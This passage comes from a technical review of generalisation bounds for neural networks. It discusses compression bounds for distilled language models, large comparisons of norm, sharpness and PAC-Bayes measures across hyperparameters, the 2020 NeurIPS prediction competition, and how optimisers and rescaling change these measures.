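| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |

These totals match the reported finding that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy. The bounds also exceed the original Qwen model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the student learned something in training that carries over to new prompts from the same source. Some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, which was strict for database queries.

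Zhu and colleagues tried ten settings for the number of quantisation levels and reported the tightest bound. They count four bits for this choice in the description, but the 2.2-point sampling term still assumes that the model was chosen without looking at the sample. Correcting for the ten choices would add about 0.6 points.

They propose using such bounds to certify a specialised model before deployment, but a held-out test is better for that purpose. With 4,096 prompts kept out of training, the test's margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, and the result would apply directly to the teacher. The compression bound applies instead to the distilled student, which keeps only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and it subtracts a larger penalty. The bound's advantage is scientific, because it relates accuracy on new prompts to the small amount of information that training added.

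*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* extends the idea by leaving the weights unchanged and measuring the information in the prompt. For a hate speech detection task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" contained 17.4 nats of information, or about 25 bits, under a language model prior. With at most 160 examples, its error bound was 46.8%, just below the 50% expected from guessing, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt optimised only for accuracy had 83.3 nats. Its test error was 14.1%, but its bound was 95.3% when adjusted to the same number of examples, so the bound exaggerated a small difference in test error.

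### Valid for every optimiser, non-vacuous for few

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues holds for any model the code can describe, whatever optimiser, learning rate or teacher produced it. Yet when they trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA, even at rank 1, the bounds were vacuous at every quantisation level they tried. With 450,000 prompts, the penalty exceeds 100 points once the description is longer than about 1.03 million bits, so an adapter with more than about 1.03 million weights is over the limit even at one bit per weight. Ordinary LoRA on a smaller model with 2 billion weights gave bounds slightly better than guessing, but below that model's accuracy before training.

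The bound therefore remains valid when the training setup changes, but it can become vacuous. This happens when someone switches from TinyLoRA to LoRA, even though the LoRA teacher is the more accurate model.

Within TinyLoRA, though, the penalty is stable. Each of the 3,984 numbers has five possible values, so even a basic code with three bits per number needs no more than 12,036 bits in total. For the mathematics prompts, that limits the total penalty to 13 points, whatever the optimiser, learning rate or random seed. The choice of optimiser can then affect the bound mainly through training accuracy. The same applies to image classifiers trained with a fixed d and L.

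This argument rests on the formula, and the experiments barely test it. Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates but reported a bound only for the run with the highest training reward. Finzi and colleagues used existing checkpoints. In their 2022 image experiments, Lotfi and colleagues tried four learning rates for the quantisation stage and reported the best result. Their comparison of small-batch and full-dataset training therefore remains the most relevant evidence.

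### Do tight compression bounds explain generalisation?

Lotfi and colleagues say in the title of their 2022 paper that they can. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of that paper and of the later ones by Lotfi and Finzi, defends the same view in his 2025 paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

They explain the random-label experiment by arguing that real data have structure, that networks fitted to structured data have short descriptions, and that a short description guarantees a small gap between training and test error. There is evidence for each step. Shuffling the labels removes the structure, and a counting argument shows that networks fitted to the shuffled labels can no longer have short descriptions. The CIFAR-10 training labels take 20.3 kilobytes to write down, but a compressed network together with corrections for its mistakes takes 8.6 kilobytes, which would be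 impossible if the network had only memorised the labels. The bound also changes as expected with shuffled pixels and with rotational symmetry. It does not depend on any special property of SGD, and because the prior uses no data, the guarantee covers all of the learning.

Lotfi and colleagues found similar evidence in language models. As they compressed a model more, it lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise regular patterns. Compression therefore seems to preserve the part of the model that generalises.

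Zhang and Louis accept that the bounds are tight but deny that this makes them an explanation of generalisation. They recomputed the 2022 bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of training data and separated the quantised network's training error from the divergence, which here is the description length. The training error was large and grew with the amount of data until it was close to the quantised network's test error. The divergence stayed almost flat as the data grew, at both d = 3,500 and d = 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because the training error is large, and so reflect the quality of the compression rather than explain why the original network generalises.

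The flat divergence is weaker evidence than it looks. With d and L fixed, the description can hardly get longer as data are added, so the flatness is largely a result of the set-up. When Lotfi and colleagues chose d separately for each dataset, the best description grew from 0.4 kilobytes on MNIST to 4.1 on CIFAR-100. A constant description length is not necessarily a fault, either. A correct rule takes the same number of bits to describe after a million confirming examples as after a thousand, and the penalty still shrinks because the description length is divided by n.

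The objection about training error is much harder to answer. By the calculation in the table above, training error accounts for about 32 of the 58 points in the CIFAR-10 bound and about 73 of the 93.5 on ImageNet. The penalty is larger than the training error only on the easier datasets. For the purposes of the bound, a model with 3,500 adjustable numbers and 50,000 examples is also not overparameterised, and classical theory already explains why small models have small generalisation gaps. The puzzle is why networks that fit every training example still do well on new ones, and the compressed CIFAR-10 network does not fit every training example.

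Defenders can reply that the existence of such a small model tells us something about the architecture. A random set of 3,500 directions in an arbitrary class of functions would not normally contain a useful image classifier, so the architecture must favour the kind of function needed to classify images. This is a good argument that simplicity matters, but it does not show that the fully trained network is simple. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate the compressed model to the uncompressed one, and a disagreement bound connects the two only loosely.

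A LLaMA2 model quantised after ordinary training still writes good text, so the objection that the certified model is a poor substitute for the real one is much weaker for large language models. But the quantised model is still large, since 70 billion weights at 2 bits each take 17.5 gigabytes. The bound is non-vacuous because there are more than eight training tokens for every bit of the model. It covers only the contexts in the training data.

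## Large comparisons of measures across learning rates, widths and depths

Most of the evidence on tracking comes from two studies, published in 2019 and 2020, that each trained about 10,000 image classifiers. Both tested quantities such as norms, margins and tolerance of noise, which are quicker to compute than the non-vacuous bounds described so far. Many of these quantities come from published bounds with constants or smaller terms left out, so their values are not valid bounds. Neither study included the non-vacuous bounds. Jiang and colleagues considered optimising a PAC-Bayes bound for each network, as Dziugaite and Roy had done, but it would have taken too much computing.

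### The 2019 study: seven hyperparameters

Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures on 2,187 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The results were consistent when they repeated the experiment five times and when they ran it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

The optimiser was one of their seven hyperparameters. They tested SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), Adam, and RMSProp (which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients). They tuned the learning rates separately, using 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for SGD and 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001 for the other two. Switching from SGD to Adam in this study therefore also means switching to a much lower learning rate.

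Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.01 so that differences in the remaining loss would not predict the generalisation gap. This only partly worked, because they saved time by estimating the loss from 100 random batches, and the final losses still varied slightly. The final loss had a Ψ, the correlation with the gap averaged over the seven hyperparameters, of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the size of the weights.

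The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the generalisation gap when one hyperparameter changes. Ignoring ties, a correlation of τ means that the measure orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so 0.82 means 91% and −0.91 means less than 5%.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
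| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on zero | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
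| Spectral-norm bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| *True gap plus random noise* | *0.38* | *0.66* | *0.54* | *0.72* | *0.37* | *0.39* | *0.36* | *0.49* |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and sums the products. Gradient noise is the variation in the gradient between batches. The last row is a benchmark, for which Jiang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gap and scored the result as if it were a measure.

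For all seven hyperparameters, the spectral-norm bound moved in the opposite direction to the generalisation gap more often than not. Most measures did poorly on dropout, because more dropout reduced the gap in about 98% of comparisons but usually increased the norms. The path norm had a positive score for dropout, but that score is doubtful because an appendix to the study gives −0.19.

The best measure was sharpness relative to weight size. It is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, in proportion to their size, that keeps training error below 10% even in the most damaging direction found. It scored higher overall than the noisy true gap, but it is not a bound. When Jiang and colleagues put the same kind of perturbation into a full bound with the prior centred on zero, Ψ fell to −0.06.

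The PAC-Bayes measure's score also depended on where the prior was centred. With equal noise on all weights, it was 0.36 for a prior centred on zero but only 0.07 for one centred on the random starting weights. Dziugaite and Roy had found that centring the prior on the starting weights gave much smaller bounds. The same choice can therefore help make a bound non-vacuous and make it worse at tracking generalisation.

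None of the measures predicted the effect of the optimiser well. The best, based on weight norms and margins, had a correlation of 0.38, which means it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. But the noisy true gap scored only 0.37, which suggests that many of the differences between optimisers were small. The differences also had no consistent direction. Jiang and colleagues expected SGD to give the smallest gap, followed by Adam and then RMSProp, but this order was right in only about 47% of comparisons.

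### The 2020 study: failures in particular settings

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 of these measures, adjusted for training-set size, on 1,000 training settings with ten random seeds each. They compared the measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment (a pair of settings that differ in one choice). The results for individual hyperparameters are more informative than this overall result.

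The effect of training-set size on the generalisation gap was the easiest to predict, and most measures predicted it correctly. This is partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided each measure by the square root of the number of examples, so it falls as data are added unless its complexity term grows faster than that square root. In some shallow, narrow networks, the complexity terms of some measures based on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) did grow faster, so those measures increased with more data while the true gap shrank.

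When depth changed, every measure failed to predict generalisation in at least one environment, and many failed in most of them. A PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight was among the better ones. It did well when depth increased from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every depth change.

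Changes in width also produced a worst-case score close to 1 for every measure, although few of these environments had a clear enough difference in generalisation to test.

When the learning rate varied, norm-based measures did better than the others. The study used only SGD with momentum and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, so this result does not cover other optimisers or learning rates outside that range.

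Failures often clustered in a small part of the grid. On SVHN, the PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred on zero had a sign-error above 1% in only ten depth environments. All ten involved the wider networks, the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set (6,250 examples).

### Why only 328 width environments survived

The study had 4,000 environments in which only the width changed, and the noise filter removed all but 328. The widest networks had only twice as many filters per layer as the narrowest (400 versus 200), and even the narrowest had far more weights than they needed to fit the data. Changing the width therefore had little effect on the test error.

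Dziugaite and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to decide whether a measured difference in error could be trusted, which led to the filter's threshold of about two percentage points. The threshold is strict because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. For two networks with 20% error, each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the filter discards some differences more than three times the standard error. The filter also required each environment to retain the equivalent of at least 12 equally weighted pairs out of its 100.

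The 328 comparisons also seem to include each pair of settings twice, once in each direction, which would leave about 164 distinct comparisons. Ten pairs of widths, combined with 200 choices of the other settings, make 2,000 comparisons, and counting both directions gives 4,000.

The width results therefore describe only the 8% of environments in which increasing the width by at most a factor of two changed test error by about two points or more. In the other 92%, a good bound should hardly change, but the study does not test whether the bounds meet this requirement.

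Jiang and colleagues kept the noisy comparisons, which pulls scores towards zero. Their widths varied by a factor of four, but the wider network had the smaller generalisation gap in only about 59% of comparisons on CIFAR-10. Neither study is a strong test of robustness to width.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

In both studies, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of noise tolerance did well on average, and measures based on spectral norms did badly. The studies disagree most clearly about depth on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues found several measures with correlations above 0.8, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average.

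The studies differ in how they scored the measures and in which networks they trained. The table compares the networks.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | SGD with momentum |
| Depth, in blocks | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Filters per layer | 192, 384, 768 | 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | none |
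| Weight decay | none and two positive values | none |
| Training-set size | not varied | 6,250 to 50,000 |
| Datasets | analysed separately | pooled in the main analysis |

Different scoring methods explain much of the difference between the two studies' overall verdicts. Jiang and colleagues averaged over environments, which hides isolated failures, and analysed one dataset at a time. Dziugaite and colleagues looked for the worst case across both datasets. But these choices can't explain the disagreement about depth, which remains when both studies report averages for CIFAR-10 alone. The noise filter can't easily explain it either, because removing noisy pairs generally improved the measures' scores.

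The two studies also used different networks. Two thirds of the settings in the 2019 study used dropout, and none in the 2020 study did. The 2019 study doubled the depth at each step, while the 2020 study often added a single block. Dziugaite and colleagues report that their smaller CIFAR-10 networks overfitted badly.

The 2019 scores for depth may also be weak evidence about the measures themselves. In that study, deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95% of comparisons, so any formula that always fell with depth would score 0.91, whatever the trained weights were. The path norm scored only slightly higher, at 0.93.

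A clearer example is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which scored −0.91 for depth. A rescaled version, which takes a root of the product and multiplies by the number of layers, scored +0.91. The two versions had identical scores for the other six hyperparameters, so the depth score came from how the formula treats the number of layers. Such formulas would lose their advantage if extra depth helped less reliably in the 2020 networks, which seems likely given their overfitting.

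Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied another collection of networks and found that measures of the overall size of the weights did well when networks of all depths were ranked together, but could do badly among networks of the same depth. Measures based on the shape of the distribution of a weight matrix's values showed the opposite pattern. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

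### The 2020 prediction competition

Martin and Mahoney's networks came from the NeurIPS competition "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning". Entrants, who did not see the test data, wrote programs that each took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* describes eight tasks, each with its own collection of networks. Entrants had full access to two tasks and received scores on two more during development, while the final ranking depended on four hidden tasks. The tasks covered six image datasets and varied choices such as depth, width, dropout, batch size and learning rate, but the paper does not list the optimiser among these choices for any task. During development, entries had to process a network in about five minutes on average, which discouraged bounds that need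 long optimisation.

The scoring looked at pairs of networks and asked how much the direction of change in the measure revealed about the direction of change in the gap:

1. Group the networks by their values of some hyperparameters, such as learning rate and depth.
2. Within each group, compute the mutual information between the two directions, which is zero if they are unrelated.
3. Average over the groups and divide by the largest possible value, so that a perfect measure scores 100%.
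4. Repeat for other choices of hyperparameters in step 1, and keep the lowest score.

If gaps rise and fall equally often, a measure that is right for 75% of pairs and one that is right for only 25% both score about 19%, because a reliably wrong answer is just as informative. This is a serious weakness in a test of bounds. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a spectral-norm measure with a Ψ of −0.51 scored 5.6% on this test, slightly above the 5.4% of the best sharpness measure.

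*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares how widely each class's examples are spread in the network's internal representations with how far apart the classes are. The second is how often the network misclassifies images made by averaging two training images from the same class, a version of a technique called mixup.

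The table compares this entry with another of their submissions, which measured how far blended images lie from the network's decision boundary. All scores are percentages.

| Networks trained on | Phase | Winning measure | Margin on blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | public | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| SVHN | public | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | development | 31.8 | 43.2 |
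| CINIC-10, without it | development | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| Oxford Flowers | final | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| Oxford Pets | final | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| FashionMNIST | final | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | final | 25.9 | 20.8 |

The winning measure averaged 23% on the final tasks, which means it ordered about 77% of pairs correctly. Its scores varied widely, even between the two sets of CIFAR-10 networks. The margin measure scored higher than the winner on all four earlier tasks but averaged only 14% on the final ones. Another entry, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), also notes that the best predictive measure differs from task to task.

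Neither part of the winning measure comes with a guarantee, and Natekar and Sharma present them as practical measures instead of bounds. The runner-up also lacks a guarantee. In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) measured how much a network's output changed when they altered its input images. Both entries in effect test the network on new images made from old ones, so they are closer to an improvised test set than to a theory of generalisation.

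*Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) describes a method that generates a synthetic test set and measures the network's accuracy on it. This accuracy predicts generalisation very well but, as the paper points out, does not connect it to any property of the network. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) used the competition's networks to develop a margin that takes account of the main directions in which the training images vary. Ordinary margins often failed to predict generalisation, but this one predicted it better than the other measures tested.

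### Newer comparisons are smaller

These studies are now six or seven years old, and no comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to match their combination of scale, range of measures and controlled changes. Recent papers usually propose a measure and test it on a few dozen networks at a time:

- *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses three small architectures and three image datasets, with Adam as the only optimiser.
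- *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) trains its CIFAR-10 networks with SGD on a grid of 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay. For sharpness, it reports the best correlation over several sizes of perturbation, which flatters sharpness because the choice depends on the test results.
- *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) trains at least 48 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, and keeps those with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

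The gap is largest for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The closest counterpart is *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022), which tested 28 measures on hundreds of transformers, varying the amount of data, the model size and the optimisation hyperparameters. It also tested 51 pretrained models from eight families, including GPT-2. It focused on measures that need no data, and measured how well they predicted test error directly. This is useful for choosing a model, but such a test doesn't cover most of the bounds in the earlier sections, because they depend on training error.

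*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) does vary the optimiser for GPT-2, but its three grids contain only 86 settings in total.

### Small networks, a fixed loss and rankings

The networks in the 2019 and 2020 studies were small even by the standards of the time. Dziugaite and colleagues left out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and are standard in modern networks, because it was unclear how many of the bounds would apply to networks that had them. Both studies also left out data augmentation, which often stopped networks from reaching the required loss. Their results therefore come from networks trained in a way that few people would use for a serious image classifier.

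Training to a fixed loss makes the networks easier to compare but limits what the comparison can show. In practice, people usually train for a planned number of steps or until validation error stops improving, and large language models normally finish with a loss well above zero. Stopping at a fixed loss also hides any later change in a measure after the network has fitted the data, which Zhang and Louis recommend checking.

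Both studies rank networks, so their main results do not show how close a measure comes to the true gap. In the separate straight-line test that Dziugaite and colleagues ran across 1,000 settings, many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess, and path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of noise tolerance were among the best. These measures therefore contain some information about the size of the gap, but the fitted lines depend on measured test errors, so they are not bounds computed from training data.

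A non-vacuous bound could be tested on its actual value, without a fitted line. Compression bounds with a fixed description budget would take the least compute to test, although each would still require training a separate compressed network in every setting. Testing one on the 2019 grid would show whether it follows the true risk of the compressed networks across three optimisers, and how much that risk differs from that of the ordinary networks.

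## Why norm and flatness measures change with the optimiser

None of the measures in the 2019 study predicted the effect of switching optimisers well. This is partly because norm and flatness measures depend on a network's weights, and many different sets of weights give exactly the same predictions. The optimiser and learning rate help determine which of these sets training reaches. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even though their norms differ by a factor of thousands.

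### How each measure connects to generalisation

Spectral-norm margin bounds limit how steeply a network's scores can change. Each layer can stretch an input by at most its spectral norm, and the usual non-linear step, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, adds no further stretching. Moving an input by a distance s therefore moves the network's output by at most s times the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the training margins are wide compared with this product, small changes to the weights leave the predictions as they were. A proof can then treat similar networks as one, which reduces the number of models that uniform convergence has to cover. The bounds have roughly the form

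R(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + K × (product of spectral norms) / (γ√n)

where K depends on the size of the inputs and on how the weights are spread within each layer. Zhang and Louis credit Bartlett and colleagues with the 2017 version of this argument. The product is very sensitive to the individual norms: ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 give 1,024, while ten layers with a spectral norm of 3 give 59,049.

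The path norm looks at routes through the network instead of whole layers. A ReLU network's output is a sum over paths from input to output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it, or nothing if one of its units outputs zero. If these products are small, the output cannot vary much, however many weights the network has. To compute the version that Zhang and Louis use, one squares every weight, feeds in an image made entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs:

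path norm = √( sum of the outputs / n )

Sharpness measures how quickly the training loss rises around the trained weights. Moving the weights a distance s from a minimum in a direction of curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λs². PAC-Bayes bounds link sharpness to generalisation. Noise in the weights raises the loss less at a flat minimum, so the posterior can be wider and its divergence from the prior smaller.

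Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, works out which kind of flatness this argument calls for. Suppose the prior has variance τ² in every direction, and we choose the noise to minimise the training loss plus 1/β times the divergence. The best noise variance in a direction of curvature λ is 1/(βλ + 1/τ²), and the remaining cost of curvature is

(1/2β) × sum over all directions of ln(1 + βτ²λ)

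With βτ² = 100, a direction of curvature 1 contributes ln 101 ≈ 4.6 to the sum, and a direction of curvature 100 contributes ln 10,001 ≈ 9.2, only twice as much. The largest curvature, which many studies report as "sharpness", is therefore a poor substitute for the whole sum.

### The same function with different weights

Consider a network with one hidden unit and two weights, a and 1/a:

f(x) = (1/a) × ReLU(a × x)

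For any positive a, ReLU(a × x) equals a × ReLU(x), so the two weights cancel and f(x) = ReLU(x). The table compares a = 1 with a = 10. Its curvature values are for the loss ½(f(1) − 1)² on a single training example with input 1 and label 1.

| Quantity | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 |
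| Path norm | 1 | 1 |

The predictions are identical in both cases, but the squared norm and the sharpness are fifty times larger in the second. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights raises the average loss by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to flatness in 2017. As Balsubramani recounts, they showed that many notions of flatness change when one rewrites the weights without changing the function, so a sharp minimum can generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

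The product of spectral norms stays at 1 here only because the rescaling applies to whole layers. Suppose there are two hidden units, and each passes its own input unchanged to its own output. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the first layer's norm to 10, but the second layer's norm stays at 1 because of the other unit. The product rises from 1 to 10 while the predictions stay the same. The path norm does not change, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 lie on the same path and cancel.

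Rescalings of this kind don't change the path norm, and Zhang and Louis chose it for their main experiments because it was a strong candidate. But in a network with normalisation layers, changing the overall scale of the weights does change it. If we double all the weights in a layer, the normalisation that follows cancels the factor of two. Doubling three such layers therefore has no effect on the predictions, but it multiplies the product along every path, and so the path norm, by 8.

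### A fixed learning rate that matches a rising one

Training can produce this change of scale by itself. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by c divides the gradient by c, because the weights must then move c times as far to change the predictions by the same amount. To follow the same course at the larger scale, each step must be c times as long, so the learning rate must be c² times as large.

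The theorem of Zhang and Louis that matches a fixed learning rate to a rising one makes this exact. The first run uses SGD with momentum γ, a fixed learning rate η and fixed weight decay λ. The second run uses

learning rate at step t = η × α^(−2t−1)

weight decay at step t = α^(2t−1) × (α² − α(1 − λη + γ) + γ) / η

with a small correction to the weight decay at step 0. If both runs start from the same weights and see the same batches, they compute the same function at every step, although the second run's weights are α^(−t) times as large. The theorem holds for values of α below 1 within a range that depends on λη and γ, and it does not cover Adam.

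Without momentum, that range runs from 1 − λη to 1, and at the lower end the second run needs no weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the lower end is α = 0.9999. At that value, the learning rate in the second run is about 500 million times as large as in the first after 100,000 steps.

Zhang and Louis tested the effect on MNIST with a fully connected network that had a normalisation step after each hidden layer and a frozen last layer. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norms and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10%. The rise in the path norm follows from the theorem. The rise in the PAC-Bayes measures is more surprising, because they depend on the size of the weights relative to the noise the network tolerates. In a fully scale-invariant network, the weights and the tolerated noise should grow together, leaving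 their ratio unchanged. The frozen last layer did not grow, so noise in that layer may have limited how much noise the network could tolerate.

### Path norms that differ by a factor of a million

Zhang and Louis tested the more practical case of an ordinary change of optimiser. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, and did not stop training early.

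| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm at the start of the curve | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily, faster than test error |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error barely differed between the three set-ups, but switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm about a millionfold, and reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it again. Dividing by √n explains only a 22-fold fall in the path norm between 100 and 50,000 images, so most of the fall in the last row comes from the weights.

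ResNet-50 has normalisation layers, so most of its weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. This could explain why the path norm reached such different levels, although the direct test of rescaling used a different network.

A factor of a million is an extreme case. In the runs that Zhang and Louis used for their spread score, training stopped soon after the network fitted the data. For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the path norm then typically differed by a factor of 4.8 between runs with nearly equal test error. Dividing the path norm by the margin, a common correction for scale, reduced this factor only to 4.7.

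Changing the learning rate can also reverse the conclusion a researcher would draw about the data. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with SGD on 10,000 images from a two-class version of FashionMNIST and randomised an increasing share of the labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as the labels became noisier. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with label noise. A researcher who tried only the lower rate might conclude that noisier labels lead to simpler networks.

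Another test used MNIST with the pixels of the training and test images shuffled independently, so nothing learned from one set applied to the other. A fully connected network had a test error of 49% to 50%, close to guessing. Its path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 depending on the optimiser and stopping rule. Some of these values were lower than those of networks trained on unshuffled images, which had about 3% test error.

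### Drift after the network has fitted the data

Norms can keep changing long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero, so a network that classifies every training example correctly can still lower it by becoming more confident. In a two-class problem with a margin of 4.6, the correct class gets a probability of 99% and the loss is 0.01. Doubling the last layer's weights raises the margin to 9.2 and lowers the loss to 0.0001 without changing any predictions.

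Zhang and Louis followed ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST through training. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training data after about 27 epochs (passes through the data), and the path norm stayed near 500 and then slowly declined. With Adam at the same rate, the network took about 114 epochs, and the path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising afterwards. With Adam at 0.001, the path norm dropped quickly and then rose moderately. Test error remained on a similar scale in all three cases.

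Other measures of weight size behaved the same way. Under Adam, the overall norm and the distance from the starting weights kept growing after the network had fitted the data, while under SGD they levelled off. The inverse margin settled near a lower limit under both optimisers. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth in the network's confidence, while SGD with momentum limits it.

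The drift makes comparisons depend on when training stops. If one network trains for 50 epochs after reaching perfect training accuracy and another for 500, a difference in their norms may reflect only the extra training.

### An explanation from linear regression

Free scale can explain why the path norm reaches different levels, but not why its curve changes shape as the training set grows. To explain the change in shape, Zhang and Louis use linear regression, where they can calculate the norm exactly.

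When there are more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Suppose that training picks the one with the smallest ℓ_p norm, which is (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for some p above 1 and up to 2. We then measure a possibly different norm of that solution, its ℓ_r norm. Its behaviour as examples are added depends on both numbers:

- If r < 2(p − 1), the norm keeps moving in one direction.
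- If r > 2(p − 1), it levels off.

When r = 1.5, the norm keeps changing if training reaches the solution with p = 2, because the threshold is then 2. If training reaches the solution with p = 1.5, the threshold is 1 and the norm levels off. The same norm is measured in both cases, but the curve has a different shape because training reached a different solution.

Zhang and Louis saw the same switch in diagonal linear networks, a simple model in which changing the training dynamics changes the effective value of p. They propose that the choice of optimiser and learning rate has a similar effect in ResNet-50. This is an analogy, since nobody has identified the norm that Adam or SGD minimises in a deep network. More generally, how a norm scales with data depends both on its formula and on how training chooses among the solutions that fit the data.

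The two solutions in the regression example are different functions and may generalise differently, so the change in the norm is not always an artefact of how the function is parameterised. In the ResNet-50 experiments, networks with different norms had nearly equal test errors, but they may still have computed different functions.

### A steadier measure that misses the difficulty of the data

A PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well in the 2019 study, and it is much less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm. Zhang and Louis calculate it as

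(1/√n) × √( ‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10 )

where ‖w‖ is the norm of all the weights together and σ reflects how much noise the network tolerates. Large weights or a low tolerance for noise raise the value.

When ResNet-50 was trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with training sets of increasing size, test error differed clearly between the three datasets. It was lowest and fell fastest on MNIST, and it fell most slowly on CIFAR-10. The flatness measure had nearly the same value and slope on all three. Switching from Adam to SGD shifted all three flatness curves up slightly but did not separate them.

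This could happen if ‖w‖/σ in the formula hardly depends on the dataset, because the measure would then fall roughly as 1/√n on every dataset, whatever the test error. The network can fit the training images in all three datasets, and a noise tolerance calculated from those images may not reflect that CIFAR-10 is harder to generalise on.

The measure is also only relatively steady. In the label-noise experiment at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam as the labels became noisier, but stayed between 12 and 13 under SGD. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 gave values around 8, with a slight dip at intermediate noise levels. At the higher rate, switching the optimiser therefore changed the measure by a factor of about three, while label noise changed it by at most a third under Adam. All these values are above 1, so they would be vacuous as bounds on an error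 rate.

The path norm and this flatness measure fail in different ways. The path norm changes strongly with the data, but whether it rises or falls depends on the learning rate. The flatness measure is more predictable but carries little information about the data.

### Why sharpness follows the learning rate

Sharpness is more directly connected to the learning rate. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum along a direction of curvature λ by |1 − ηλ|. The distance therefore shrinks when λ is below 2/η and grows when λ is above it. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the factor is 0.5 for a curvature of 150 and 1.5 for a curvature of 250.

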